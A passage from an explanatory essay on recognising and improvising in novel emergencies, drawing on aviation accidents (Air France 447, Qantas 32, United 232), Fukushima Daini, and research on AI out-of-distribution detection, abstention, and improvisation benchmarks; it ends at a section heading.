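Fixation is holding on to one explanation, or one part of the problem, while evidence against it accumulates. Plan continuation is carrying on with a plan after the conditions that justified it have changed. In 97 percent of unstabilized approaches, the crew went on to land. Some of these landings may be examples of plan continuation, although in other cases the crew probably judged correctly that landing was safe.

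Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from surprise, meaning any mismatch with what a person expected. A crew can be surprised by a slow fuel leak without being startled, or startled by a loud bang they knew was coming.

Surprise and startle can make each other worse. A surprised person has to switch frames, which takes mental effort, and the stress that comes with startle leaves less capacity for it. If the person still can't make sense of what is happening, the stress increases.

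### An expected and an unexpected stall

Landman and colleagues tested the effect of surprise on 20 airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours. The pilots had to recover from an aerodynamic stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The remedy is to lower the nose. Just before the test, every pilot was briefed on the standard recovery procedure and practiced it in a moving simulator.

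Each pilot then went through the same stall twice. The experimenters caused it by adding a strong tailwind, which cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and by secretly adjusting the trim to raise the nose. In one condition, they had told the pilot that a stall would occur at a landmark. In the other, the pilot believed that the stall exercises were over and that a study of disorientation had begun. He expected to start a climb at the landmark. Just before he reached it, the experimenters drew his eyes away from the instruments by asking him to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. Half the pilots had the expected stall first, and half had the unexpected one first.

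The experimenters checked the recorded control movements against four criteria based on the recovery procedure.

| Criterion | Pilots who met it, stall expected | Pilots who met it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose enough, and raise it again without a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
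| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more criteria in the unexpected stall than in the expected one, and 14 of the 20 met fewer. On average, they took 4.1 seconds to make their first significant control movement in the unexpected stall, up from 2.0 in the expected one. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their surprise at 8.4 in the unexpected stall and 1.4 in the expected one. Their anxiety ratings didn't differ significantly, so the effect probably came more from the mismatch between what they expected and what happened than from fear. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch."

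The pilots in the unexpected stall were also looking away and preparing to climb, so the experiment measured the combined effect of surprise and distraction. The distraction alone may explain part of the two-second delay. All the pilots recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Landman and colleagues also point out that many failed some criteria even when they expected the stall, so more thorough training might have protected them.

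Nothing about the stall was new, and the pilots had practiced the right response shortly before. People who misunderstand a situation can fail to use what they know, even when they are competent to handle it.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. The final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reconstructs what happened.

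The crew quickly noticed that something was wrong. Within 11 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, the monitoring copilot said that they had lost the speeds. But the copilot who was flying had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft was climbing and slowing down. The monitoring copilot saw the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose for a while, but not by enough. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it, and the one flying kept pulling the nose up, the opposite of what a stall requires.

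Both copilots had practiced flying with unreliable airspeed a few months earlier. In that exercise the speed readings disagreed, but the screen showed no fault messages. Over the Atlantic, many messages appeared in quick succession, and none identified the airspeed problem. The BEA thinks this difference may explain why the crew didn't connect what they saw with the procedure they had learned. In Klein's terms, the situation didn't look like the pattern they had in memory.

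The BEA considers several explanations for the pilot's inputs. Startle probably explains why his first movements were so violent. His attention may then have become fixed on keeping the wings level, or on the speed and the messages. He may also have been making, perhaps without realizing it, the climb he had wanted before the autopilot disconnected, which would be plan continuation. These are all inferences from recorded data and speech, because he never told his colleague what he was trying to do.

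He may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast, which would have explained much of what he felt and heard. The loud airflow and shaking fitted that belief, since many pilots wrongly associate such shaking with excessive speed. At one point he said he had the impression that they had speed, and he moved the thrust levers to idle. If he believed the aircraft was too fast, the stall warning would have made no sense to him.

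The warning system then gave misleading feedback. When the measured speeds fell very low, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose made the readings valid and brought the warning back, and raising it stopped the warning again. At least twice the pilot responded to the returning warning by pulling up. By then, according to the BEA, only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

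In similar incidents that the BEA studied, almost all the crews who heard the stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. The warning can sound briefly in ordinary turbulence without anything serious following. Those crews' disbelief makes it hard to blame the failure on two unusually poor pilots.

### Qantas 32

On November 4, 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst four minutes after takeoff from Singapore, with 469 people on board. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, fragments damaged about 650 wires, and the crew heard two loud bangs. They knew immediately that an engine had failed, but they didn't know how much of the aircraft still worked.

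The aircraft's monitoring system displayed messages and checklists for each fault it detected. In an interview with Shorrock (2019), in *QF32*, the captain, Richard de Crespigny, estimated that the crew worked through about 100 checklists in the air, where a pilot in a simulator might do four. Some of the checklists were wrong and would have made matters worse. Because so many wires had been cut, the computers often couldn't distinguish a reading of zero from no reading. Eventually, he said, his mental model of the aircraft failed. He asked whether anybody understood the fuel system, and nobody answered.

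De Crespigny then switched from asking what had failed to asking what still worked. He remembered that Gene Kranz, the NASA flight director, had told his team to do the same during the Apollo 13 emergency. Flight Safety Australia quotes de Crespigny on the result: "you build yourself basically a Cessna out of the parts that are left." A light aircraft needs fuel, wings, controls, wheels and brakes, and the crew could check for each of these. This gave them much less to consider, and they didn't need to understand every fault.

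The crew also checked whether the screens were right. When a reader asked how they had recognized the wrong checklists, de Crespigny (2012) replied in *QF32 Book* that his first rule was "Never act on a single indication." Before carrying out a checklist, they looked for signs of the same fault in related systems. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing. Before landing, the crew slowed the aircraft at a safe height to see whether it would stay controllable. They landed after an hour and 50 minutes, and nobody was hurt.

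The circumstances of the two flights differed greatly, which makes it hard to compare them as a failure and a success of the same skill. The A380's autopilot still worked, there were five pilots in the cockpit, and the crew had enough fuel to spend about 50 minutes on the initial procedures. The Air France copilots had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, at night and in cloud, with the aircraft already climbing. The idea of asking what still works comes from the captain's own account. In an interview for Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016), he said that any Qantas crew would have been just as successful.

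### Scores and thresholds in machines

A machine-learning system has a similar problem under distribution shift, when the situations it meets differ from the data it learned from. Engineers try to catch such cases with out-of-distribution detection. The system calculates a score for how familiar a case is or how certain its prediction is. It acts if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains, meaning that it stops or asks a person.

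The simplest score is the system's own confidence. Suppose a camera system has learned to label objects on the road as cars, trucks or cyclists. It divides 100 percent among the three labels, and for a clear picture of a truck it might give "truck" 98 percent. If a loose horse appears, the system still has to use the same three labels. It may give "cyclist" 90 percent because the horse is tall and narrow and has moving legs. The score measures how well a label fits relative to the other two, so it can be high even when none of them fits.

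A different kind of score comes from comparing the answers of an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same task from different random starting points. If four models call the horse a cyclist, a truck, a car and a cyclist, their disagreement is a reason to stop. But models that learned from the same pictures can also agree on a wrong answer.

A threshold is meaningful only if engineers know how often a given score is right. A system is calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are correct. Engineers check this on cases like those in the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) altered test data by increasing amounts, for example by blurring images, and found that models well calibrated on familiar data were not necessarily well calibrated on the altered data. Ensembles did better than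 most of the alternatives, but they also got worse. Confidence scores therefore become less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when an operator most needs them.

The autopilot on Air France 447 followed a rule of this kind, although engineers had written it by hand. When the computers detected that the speed readings conflicted, the autopilot disconnected. This was a reasonable way to avoid flying on false data, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so two startled pilots had to take over. The computers also didn't display the conflict they had detected. Abstention is safer for a warehouse robot, which can stand still until someone comes, though frequent requests for help can overload the people who answer them.

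### Rare novelty and false alarms

When novel situations are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If 10 of every 100,000 situations are novel, a detector that catches 95 percent of them and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary situations will produce about 105 false alarms for each correct one.

| | Novel | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.5 | 999.9 | 1,009.4 |
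| No alarm | 0.5 | 98,990.1 | 98,990.6 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms for 9 or 10 true ones. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

P = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × a),

where r is the share of situations that are novel, d the share of novel situations the detector catches, and a the false alarm rate. With the numbers above, P is 0.94 percent, or about one alarm in 106. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.0095 percent, one in 10,500 ordinary situations. Catching more of the novel cases hardly helps. A perfect detection rate would raise P only to 0.99 percent.

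Overall accuracy hides this problem. The detector classifies 99 percent of situations correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would be correct in 99.99 percent of them.

Pilots who distrust a stall warning at cruising altitude are reasoning in a similar way, though without numbers. The BEA notes that a pilot is unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times in a career, so a false or harmless alarm seems more likely. Yet an alarm that is probably false can still deserve a response. If responding prevents the harm whenever the alarm is genuine, 1,009 responses prevent 9.5 harmful outcomes, or one for about every 106 responses. Responding to every alarm is therefore worthwhile if the harm is more than about 106 times as bad as the burden of one response. A fatal crash is clearly that much worse than briefly and carefully lowering the nose, but a dropped parcel may not be that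 much worse than what a delivery robot would have to do to prevent it.

A second check can also reduce the false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examines each alarm, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about nine novel situations and ten ordinary ones pass both checks. Nearly half the remaining alarms are then genuine, but one novel case in ten is missed. De Crespigny's rule about single indications works on the same principle. The checks must be independent, however, and on Qantas 32 one damaged bundle of wires could produce false readings in several systems at once. Looking at the wing through a cabin window was a better check because it didn't depend on the wiring.

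### How well AI systems recognize their limits

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., 2025) casts doubt on the scores themselves. It examines image detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on familiar categories. Such a classifier learns whatever separates those categories from each other. One trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat or a dog if the picture contains a feature that happened to distinguish them in training. It can also be uncertain about an ordinary picture of a cat that looks a bit like a dog. A detector that treats uncertainty as a sign of novelty will miss the airplane and flag the cat. According to Li and colleagues, larger models and more training data don't remove this mismatch.

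Researchers can test whether language models abstain when they should by asking them questions that have no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem. The benchmark tests something narrower than recognizing novelty, because an unanswerable question can be of a very familiar type.

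Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute part of the problem to grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model that guesses can then only gain. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

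p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80 percent sure does better to abstain.

OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models along with that paper. On a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. An accuracy ranking would put the older model first, though it made almost three times as many errors. But the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. Models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how often they abstain. Newer models have since replaced both of these, so the figures don't measure how well current systems abstain.

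### People and machines on the same footing

To compare people and machines fairly, we need to know what each notices, how soon, and how often each raises a false alarm. The evidence above covers only part of this.

| Who or what | What they noticed | How soon | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots in the experiment by Landman and colleagues | A stall they had just practiced | First control movement after 4.1 seconds, against 2.0 when expected | Not measured, since the stall always came |
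| Crew of Air France 447 | Loss of the speed readings, but apparently not the stall | 11 seconds for the speeds | Unknown |
| Computers on Air France 447 | Conflicting speed readings | Almost at once | Unknown |
| Crew of Qantas 32 | Engine failure, then that many fault messages were wrong | At once for the engine, gradually for the messages | Unknown |
| Detector in the worked example | 95 percent of novel situations | Not specified | 1 percent of ordinary situations, by assumption |

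Machines are faster than people at detecting problems that engineers have programmed them to look for. The Air France computers detected the conflicting readings before the pilots did because their designers had foreseen blocked probes. This shows robustness, but not that the computers could have detected a problem their designers hadn't foreseen.

People can notice a much wider range of things, including the absence of something they expected, such as the roar of a large fire. Engineers can also have a machine predict its next sensor readings and measure how far the real ones differ. The machine can then detect odd readings, but only in the quantities it measures. The lieutenant in the burning house noticed the quiet without an instrument for loudness and without being told that loudness mattered.

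People also tend to follow a suspicion with a quick check. When the Qantas crew doubted a message, they checked a related system, which took little time and required no one outside the aircraft. A human false alarm can end this way within seconds, and nobody records it. A machine that can only act or stop cannot check first, so its false alarms are more disruptive even if they are no more frequent. Engineers can add such a check, for instance by letting a robot move its camera before it calls for help.

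The biggest gap in the evidence is the false alarm rate for people, meaning how often they take an ordinary situation for a novel one. To measure it, researchers would have to give crews and detectors the same long series of mostly ordinary flights, with a few novel events hidden among them. If novel events occurred on 10 flights in 100,000, a crew would need an average of 10,000 flights to meet one. Researchers would therefore have to make them far more common than in real flying, and the crews would soon begin to expect trouble. In the experiment by Landman and colleagues, pilots who expected trouble performed much better than those who did not.

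## Devising a response that no procedure contains

Once a crew has recognized a new problem, it still has to find a response. Improvisation here means working one out during the event with whatever is available. It usually involves five steps, though people often repeat or reorder them. They restate the goal so that it no longer depends on the equipment they have lost, take stock of what still works, find a new use for some of it, try that use a little at a time, and correct it according to what happens.

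Suppose a camper's tent pole snaps in the rain. She is stuck as long as her goal is to mend the pole, but if she thinks of her goal as staying dry, she may notice that she still has the fabric, a rope and two trees, and hang the tent from the rope. Because she has never done this and can't predict whether the fabric will tear, she ties it loosely at first, sees where the water collects, and tightens that side.

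On Qantas 32, de Crespigny reviewed what still worked, and he had enough of the normal controls left to fly the aircraft. The crew of United Airlines flight 232, however, had to find a substitute for the controls.

### United 232

On July 19, 1989, a United DC-10 was flying from Denver to Chicago at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board. It had an engine under each wing and a third in the tail. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the fan of the tail engine broke apart at 3:16 p.m. The failure disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to move the elevators, ailerons and rudder.

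The crew heard a loud bang and began the checklist for shutting down an engine. As they worked through it, the flight engineer saw that the hydraulic pressure and fluid gauges read zero. The first officer said he couldn't control the aircraft, which was descending in a right turn. The captain took over and got no response either. He then reduced the thrust of the left engine, and the wings began to level. The crew also tried the conventional remedy, a backup pump powered by a generator in the airflow, but it didn't restore pressure.

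Pilots can steer an aircraft with thrust because uneven thrust swings the nose to one side. The shape and angle of the wings then make the aircraft bank, and it turns. More thrust from both engines makes it climb, and less makes it descend. The timing is difficult because an aircraft with fixed controls oscillates around the speed at which its lift equals its weight. When it is too slow, it sinks, picks up too much speed, climbs and slows down again. On United 232, each cycle took about a minute, and the pilots could damp the cycles only by changing the thrust at the right moment.

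A change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. At its final speed of about 215 knots, the aircraft covered between two and four kilometers in that time. The pilots therefore had to make their last useful corrections well before the runway, when they could not yet know what would be wrong at touchdown.

Several people contributed to the response. An off-duty United check airman, a pilot who trains and examines other pilots, was sitting in first class and offered his help through a flight attendant. The captain invited him in and sent him back to look at the wings, where he saw that none of the main control surfaces were moving. The captain then gave him the throttles so he and the first officer could keep working with the flight controls. Because the aircraft kept pulling to the right, the two engines needed different settings, and the check airman used one hand for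 each throttle. The flight engineer later went into the cabin to inspect the tail and found damage on both sides. An air traffic controller guided them toward Sioux City, Iowa. The crew also consulted United's maintenance specialists by radio, but they had no useful advice.

The check airman, Dennis Fitch, was unusually well prepared. After a Japanese Boeing 747 lost its hydraulics and crashed in 1985, he had reportedly wondered whether pilots could control an aircraft with the throttles alone, and had tried it in a simulator. Neither United nor the captain had arranged to have someone with this experience on the flight.

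The crew dumped fuel and lowered the landing gear with a backup method. The controllers had planned for a landing on a runway almost 9,000 feet long, but the aircraft was lined up with a closed one of 6,600 feet. Left turns were difficult, so the captain continued toward the shorter runway. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose and the right wing dropped. The aircraft hit the runway at 4:00 p.m., 44 minutes after the engine failed, then rolled over, broke up and caught fire. The crash killed 111 people, and another passenger died of his injuries 31 days later, but 184 survived.

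The manufacturer, the Federal Aviation Administration and United had all considered a total loss of hydraulics too unlikely to need a procedure. United's vice president for operations told reporters that the company had thought it "extremely unlikely," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Struggle to Gain Control of Jet Told*. In the closest simulator exercise the crew had done, one of the three hydraulic systems still worked.

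After the accident, the NTSB asked airline captains, instructors and test pilots to fly the damaged aircraft in a simulator. The pilots could control speed, direction, rate of descent or the touchdown point separately, but controlling all of them at once was virtually impossible. The investigators called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event." They concluded that pilots could not be trained for the maneuver, that nobody could have landed the aircraft successfully on a runway, and that the crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations.

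That conclusion applies to a DC-10 with this damage. In 2003, a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 cargo aircraft after it took off from Baghdad, and the aircraft lost all its hydraulics. Its three crew members returned to the airport and landed using only the engines for control, and all of them survived. Crews can therefore land some aircraft manually this way in some conditions, though a single success is little evidence of how likely they are to succeed.

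The NTSB also distinguished training for the maneuver from training for teamwork. It saw the cooperation in the cockpit as evidence that cockpit resource management, which teaches crews to share information and use everyone's skills, was valuable. United had taught it for a decade. Crews could not learn from this training how to steer with the throttles, but it made a captain more likely to accept help from a passenger who had some idea how to do it.

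### Fukushima Daini

The staff at the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant had more time than the crew of United 232, but had to repair a much larger system. Daini is about ten kilometers from Fukushima Daiichi, where the tsunami of March 11, 2011 led to meltdowns. All four of Daini's reactors shut down automatically during the earthquake, but reactor fuel still produces heat after a shutdown, and pumps have to carry that heat away.

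Naohiro Masuda, who ran the plant, describes the response in slides he prepared for other nuclear operators, *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response at Fukushima* (2014). The tsunami flooded the buildings near the shore that housed the cooling pumps and their electrical panels. Only one of the panels supplying the cooling systems still worked. It served Unit 3, which kept one complete cooling system, while Units 1, 2 and 4 could no longer remove their heat in the normal way.

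The staff first had to gain time. A pump driven by the reactor's steam supplied water to Unit 1 during the first night, and the operators then used an alternative water system. By 5:22 the next morning, the pool of water that absorbs steam from the reactor was hotter than 100 degrees Celsius. An hour later, according to a log published by the plant's owner, TEPCO, the operators cooled the pool with water sent through part of a system for controlling flammable gas. They then sprayed water inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor.

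Meanwhile, teams went out in the dark to see what was left, searching among debris and open holes while tsunami warnings were still in force. The emergency center then decided which cooling systems the plant could restore fastest, and ordered what it needed. A military cargo plane brought motors from the manufacturer, and trucks brought more from another nuclear plant.

The site still had power, but not where it was needed. AESJ, Japan's Atomic Energy Society, notes that one outside power supply had survived the earthquake. The waste-processing building and the Unit 3 pump building also had working electrical panels. The staff decided to run temporary cable to the pumps from these sources and from some generator trucks. Masuda told the journalist Yoshiko Sakurai (2013) that he had posted people two meters apart to carry the cable. Each section of it was about 200 meters long and weighed a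 ton, according to Catholic University (2023).

About 200 people at Daini laid nine kilometers of cable within a day. Masuda says a job of this size normally takes 20 people more than a month, or at least 600 person-days. The Daini staff did it in about 200 person-days, so each person did at least three times as much work per day as normal, though probably over a much longer shift.

When the pressure in Unit 1 began to rise faster, Masuda changed the plan and put Unit 1 ahead of Unit 2. Outside maintenance contractors couldn't reach the site, so TEPCO's own employees had to replace motors and connect cables. The generator trucks needed fuel every three hours, which meant more trips in the dark. At 1:24 a.m. on March 14, a restored pump began to cool Unit 1. By 7:15 the next morning, all four reactors were in cold shutdown, a stable state in which the cooling water is below its boiling point.

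Writers on management have mostly credited Daini's leadership. *How the other Fukushima plant survived* (Gulati, 2014) reports that Masuda focused decisions on keeping the reactors cool and their structures intact. *The Crisis Response at the Other FUKUSHIMA* (Nakanishi, 2022) points to sensemaking, staff who could speak up without fear, and communication across organizational boundaries. These probably helped, but comparing Daini with Daiichi cannot show how much, because Daini had an outside power supply, working instruments and a usable electrical panel, while Daiichi's operators had lost most of what they needed to carry out any plan.

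### Knowledge, time, materials and authority

The two responses depended on similar resources.

| Resource | United 232 | Fukushima Daini |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Pilots who understood the effects of thrust, one of whom had tried steering with it | Staff who knew which panels could supply which pumps |
| Time | 44 minutes | Less than four days until all reactors were in cold shutdown |
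| Materials | Two working engines and a backup way to lower the landing gear | Working panels, cable, spare motors and generator trucks |
| Authority to act | A captain who could give the throttles to an off-duty colleague | A superintendent who could set priorities and change them |

Knowing the procedures would not have been enough in either case. A pilot who knows only that the throttles control speed has no reason to try turning with them. He also needs to know that uneven thrust swings the nose, a side effect that crews normally try to avoid. The people at Daini had to know which panels still worked and whether their voltage suited the pumps, since some connections needed a transformer.

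Improvisers can create some of the time they need. The captain's first change in thrust kept the aircraft flying long enough to try others, and the operators at Daini used one water supply after another while their colleagues repaired the pumps. The Air France 447 copilots had much less time before the stall, and because they misunderstood the situation, what they did in that time made it worse.

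Materials are often useful for properties nobody bought them for. Daini's waste-processing building was useful because its electrical panels worked, and they worked because the building stood far enough from the sea. A planner trying to cut costs would have no reason to count its location as emergency equipment.

Leading such a response takes more than rank. Masuda thinks the leader should decide what comes first, but that major policy changes need everyone's approval. People who have just carried a heavy cable toward one building are more likely to turn around if they understand why another has become more urgent. Both responses also required people to go beyond written procedures, which is easier when the person in charge openly accepts responsibility for it.

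These two cases don't show how often the combination works. Investigators and writers studied them because the results were better than anyone expected. Other crews may have had the same knowledge, materials and freedom, tried something sensible, and died before anyone could learn what they were attempting.

### Turning throttle steering into an autopilot

Engineers who understand why an improvisation worked can build a reliable version of it. During a flight, Bill Burcham of NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center used a napkin to sketch an automatic system for steering a plane with its engines, according to Vintage Aviation News' *Flight Test Files*. NASA first had to find out how well pilots could control a plane by working the throttles by hand. *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) reports tests with many types of aircraft,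 from small propeller planes to the Boeing 777. In every type, pilots could roughly control direction and climb or descent, but landing safely was extremely difficult.

A computer can make small, frequent corrections without tiring. The pilot tells it the desired angle of climb or descent and the desired direction, using the normal autopilot controls. It measures the actual values and adjusts the engines to reduce the difference. In simplified form, the thrust of the two wing engines is

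T_left = T₀ + a × (γ* − γ) + b × (χ* − χ)

T_right = T₀ + a × (γ* − γ) − b × (χ* − χ),

where T₀ is the current basic thrust, γ the angle of flight above or below the horizon, and χ the direction, measured clockwise. The asterisks mark the values the pilot wants, while a and b set the strength of the corrections. If the aircraft is descending too steeply, both engines get more thrust. If it needs to turn right, the left engine gets more and the right engine less. The real system also had to damp the slow cycles that had troubled the crew of United 232, and it limited how far the aircraft could bank.

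NASA landed an F-15 fighter this way in April 1993, as Kolano recounts in Flight International. Its pilot, Gordon Fullerton, had thought a safe landing with manual throttles was unlikely. NASA and its partners then adapted the system to the MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, by changing only software. On August 29, 1995, Fullerton made what NASA describes as the first landing of a transport aircraft controlled by engine power alone.

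Shortly before the first landing, the safety pilot made one small elevator correction because the aircraft was descending too fast. It touched down 25 feet left of the runway's center line, sinking at 4.5 feet per second. The second landing needed no correction from the safety pilot. A gust banked the aircraft by eight degrees at a height of 100 feet, the computer leveled it, and it landed on the center line at 4 feet per second. By comparison, United 232 descended at an average of 27 feet per second in its last 20 seconds.

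Burcham and colleagues later connected the system to the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway. All 16 pilots invited to try it made a successful approach on their first attempt. Without the radio guidance, new pilots needed three or four approaches in turbulent air before they could line up reliably with the runway, because the aircraft was so slow to turn.

The researchers also tested the system with a crew who had never seen it in use. In a simulator, they disabled all the hydraulics soon after takeoff from Los Angeles. The pilots immediately switched the system on by following a sign in the cockpit, practiced for a while, and flew an automatic approach to within 20 feet of the ground. The aircraft then floated too far along the runway, and the pilots climbed away. The test shows that an untrained crew could use the system to reach a runway, but not that they could have landed on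 it.

The flight tests had important limits. During the landings, the hydraulics were still available and a safety pilot could intervene. NASA turned off all three hydraulic systems for 25 minutes, but only at altitude. The simulator had predicted that this would raise the speed at which the aircraft settled by 20 knots. The speed fell by 20 knots instead, but the computer still controlled the aircraft normally.

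In the terms used here, the system turns a problem that required resilience into one that requires only robustness. Losing all the hydraulics surprised the crew of United 232, but for the crew of an MD-11 with this software, it would be a foreseen emergency with a prepared response. The aircraft's competence envelope is larger but still limited. If one of the two wing engines fails, the aircraft can't be steered in the same way. NASA explored pumping fuel to one side to compensate, but only in a simulator, and it didn't find a complete solution. The system never became standard equipment on airliners, so most crews today would have to improvise in a similar emergency.

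The staff at Daini made a similar change after 2011. They stored spare motors and cables, installed connections for generator trucks, and set up teams that practice once or twice a month replacing motors, repairing pumps, laying cable and clearing debris. Masuda calls these measures resilience and compares them to having a spare tire, the tools, and the skill to change it. Under the narrower definition used here, a spare tire provides robustness rather than resilience, but the teams' skills could also help when something else breaks.

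### Games without instructions

NASA's software carried out a response that people had already devised. Recent AI systems can also solve some unfamiliar problems on their own. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests general reasoning, released a benchmark for this ability, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player is given a simple game on a colored grid, without instructions, and has to try the available actions to learn what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan. People can solve all of these games.

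The best AI model at the time of release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 99.9 percent on another, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software around a model that shows it the state of the game, passes on its actions, and determines how much of the game's history it can still see.

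The standard harness treats models from different companies alike, so 62.7 percent is the score comparable with 0.50. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation published both results on the same day for the same model, so the 37-point difference reflects the change of harness rather than progress over time. Most of the improvement since March remains on the standard harness.

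Both figures depend on how many actions the player needed, as well as how many games it won. Full marks require finishing every game about as efficiently as people do, so a system that wins by trying almost everything gets a low score. The benchmark is relevant to improvisation because someone in an emergency can't try almost everything either.

The lower figure is better for comparing models, but the higher one may be more relevant for judging a complete product, if the product comes with the same software. The gap also suggests that keeping track of earlier attempts is a large part of solving an unfamiliar problem. At Daini, the emergency center similarly displayed the condition of each reactor so that people did not have to remember everything or work from old information.

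The games are new to the player, but it knows that it is in a game and that a solution exists. The crew of United 232 did not know whether a landing was possible or whether their next attempt would make the aircraft uncontrollable.

### Finding new uses for objects

Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether AI can find unusual uses for ordinary things. For *MacGyver*, they collected more than 1,600 practical problems in which the obvious tool is missing and something else has to take its place, then compared answers from people and language models. People did well in familiar situations, but their performance varied more when a problem required specialist knowledge. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible steps. They did better when asked to check each step and revise their plans.

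A plan that nobody has to carry out can look better than it is, so *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested plans on robots. A language model received a description of the task, the objects and the robot's limits. It picked out the relevant properties, made a plan, calculated the positions and wrote the code. In one task, a four-legged robot had to get from one sofa to another across a gap that was too wide for it, so it pushed a surfboard over the gap as a bridge. In another, a robot arm used a hammer to reach a carton of milk.

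These robots found a new use for an object, which is the third step of improvisation. But the researchers had done much of the second step for them by describing what was available and providing basic movements such as pushing and grasping. A robot in a damaged building would have to find a plank itself and determine whether it is rotten.

Both studies used language models that are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The more recent *PhysToolBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has over 1,000 questions about pictures. The easiest test whether a model can recognize a tool, harder ones whether it understands how the tool works, and the hardest whether it can work out how to make a substitute from other objects. The 32 models tested had serious gaps in their understanding of tools. Newer models may do better, but a correct answer about a picture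 is weaker evidence of an ability to improvise than a repair that holds.

### Repairing software while it runs

Software operations offer a more realistic test, because an AI agent (a language model that can carry out a series of actions and see their results) can use the same commands as a human engineer. Companies keep engineers on call to diagnose failures in websites and other online services, and researchers can reproduce such failures on test systems.

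*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), led by IBM researchers, tests AI agents by running applications and introducing faults into them. The agent receives alerts, can inspect logs and measurements, and has to find the cause and restore the service. The first version had 94 scenarios from three areas of IT work, and agents resolved 13.8 percent of those involving service failures.

In *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), from a group that included Microsoft researchers, agents also work on a running application with artificial faults. The benchmark separately scores how well they notice a failure, locate it, explain its cause and repair it. The best agent in the first tests succeeded at about 59 percent of the tasks. It was better at noticing failures than at repairing them, so the overall rate overstates how well it could repair failures on its own.

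*OpenRCA* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 335 failures from three business software systems, with about 68 gigabytes of recorded data. An AI agent only has to identify the cause of each failure and can't change the systems. The best model, Claude 3.5, succeeded in 11.34 percent of cases, even with an agent program built for the task.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Best or reported success rate |
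|---|---|---|
| ITBench | Diagnoses and repairs faults in a running application | 13.8 percent of service failures |
| AIOpsLab | Notices, locates, explains and repairs faults in a running application | About 59 percent of tasks |
| OpenRCA | Finds the causes of recorded failures | 11.34 percent of failures |

The rates are not comparable with each other, because noticing that a service is down is much easier than finding one cause among gigabytes of data. They also come from 2024 models, which have since been replaced by far more capable ones, so we can't conclude from them that today's agents fail at most of these tasks.

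The benchmarks also mix ordinary repair work with improvisation. If a service fails because someone entered a wrong port number, an experienced engineer will recognize the pattern and correct the number. An agent that does the same has diagnosed a fault but has not devised anything new. A better test of improvisation would make the usual repair impossible. For example, the backup might be damaged, so the agent would have to reconstruct the data from copies that other services keep for other purposes.

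### When a wrong attempt does damage

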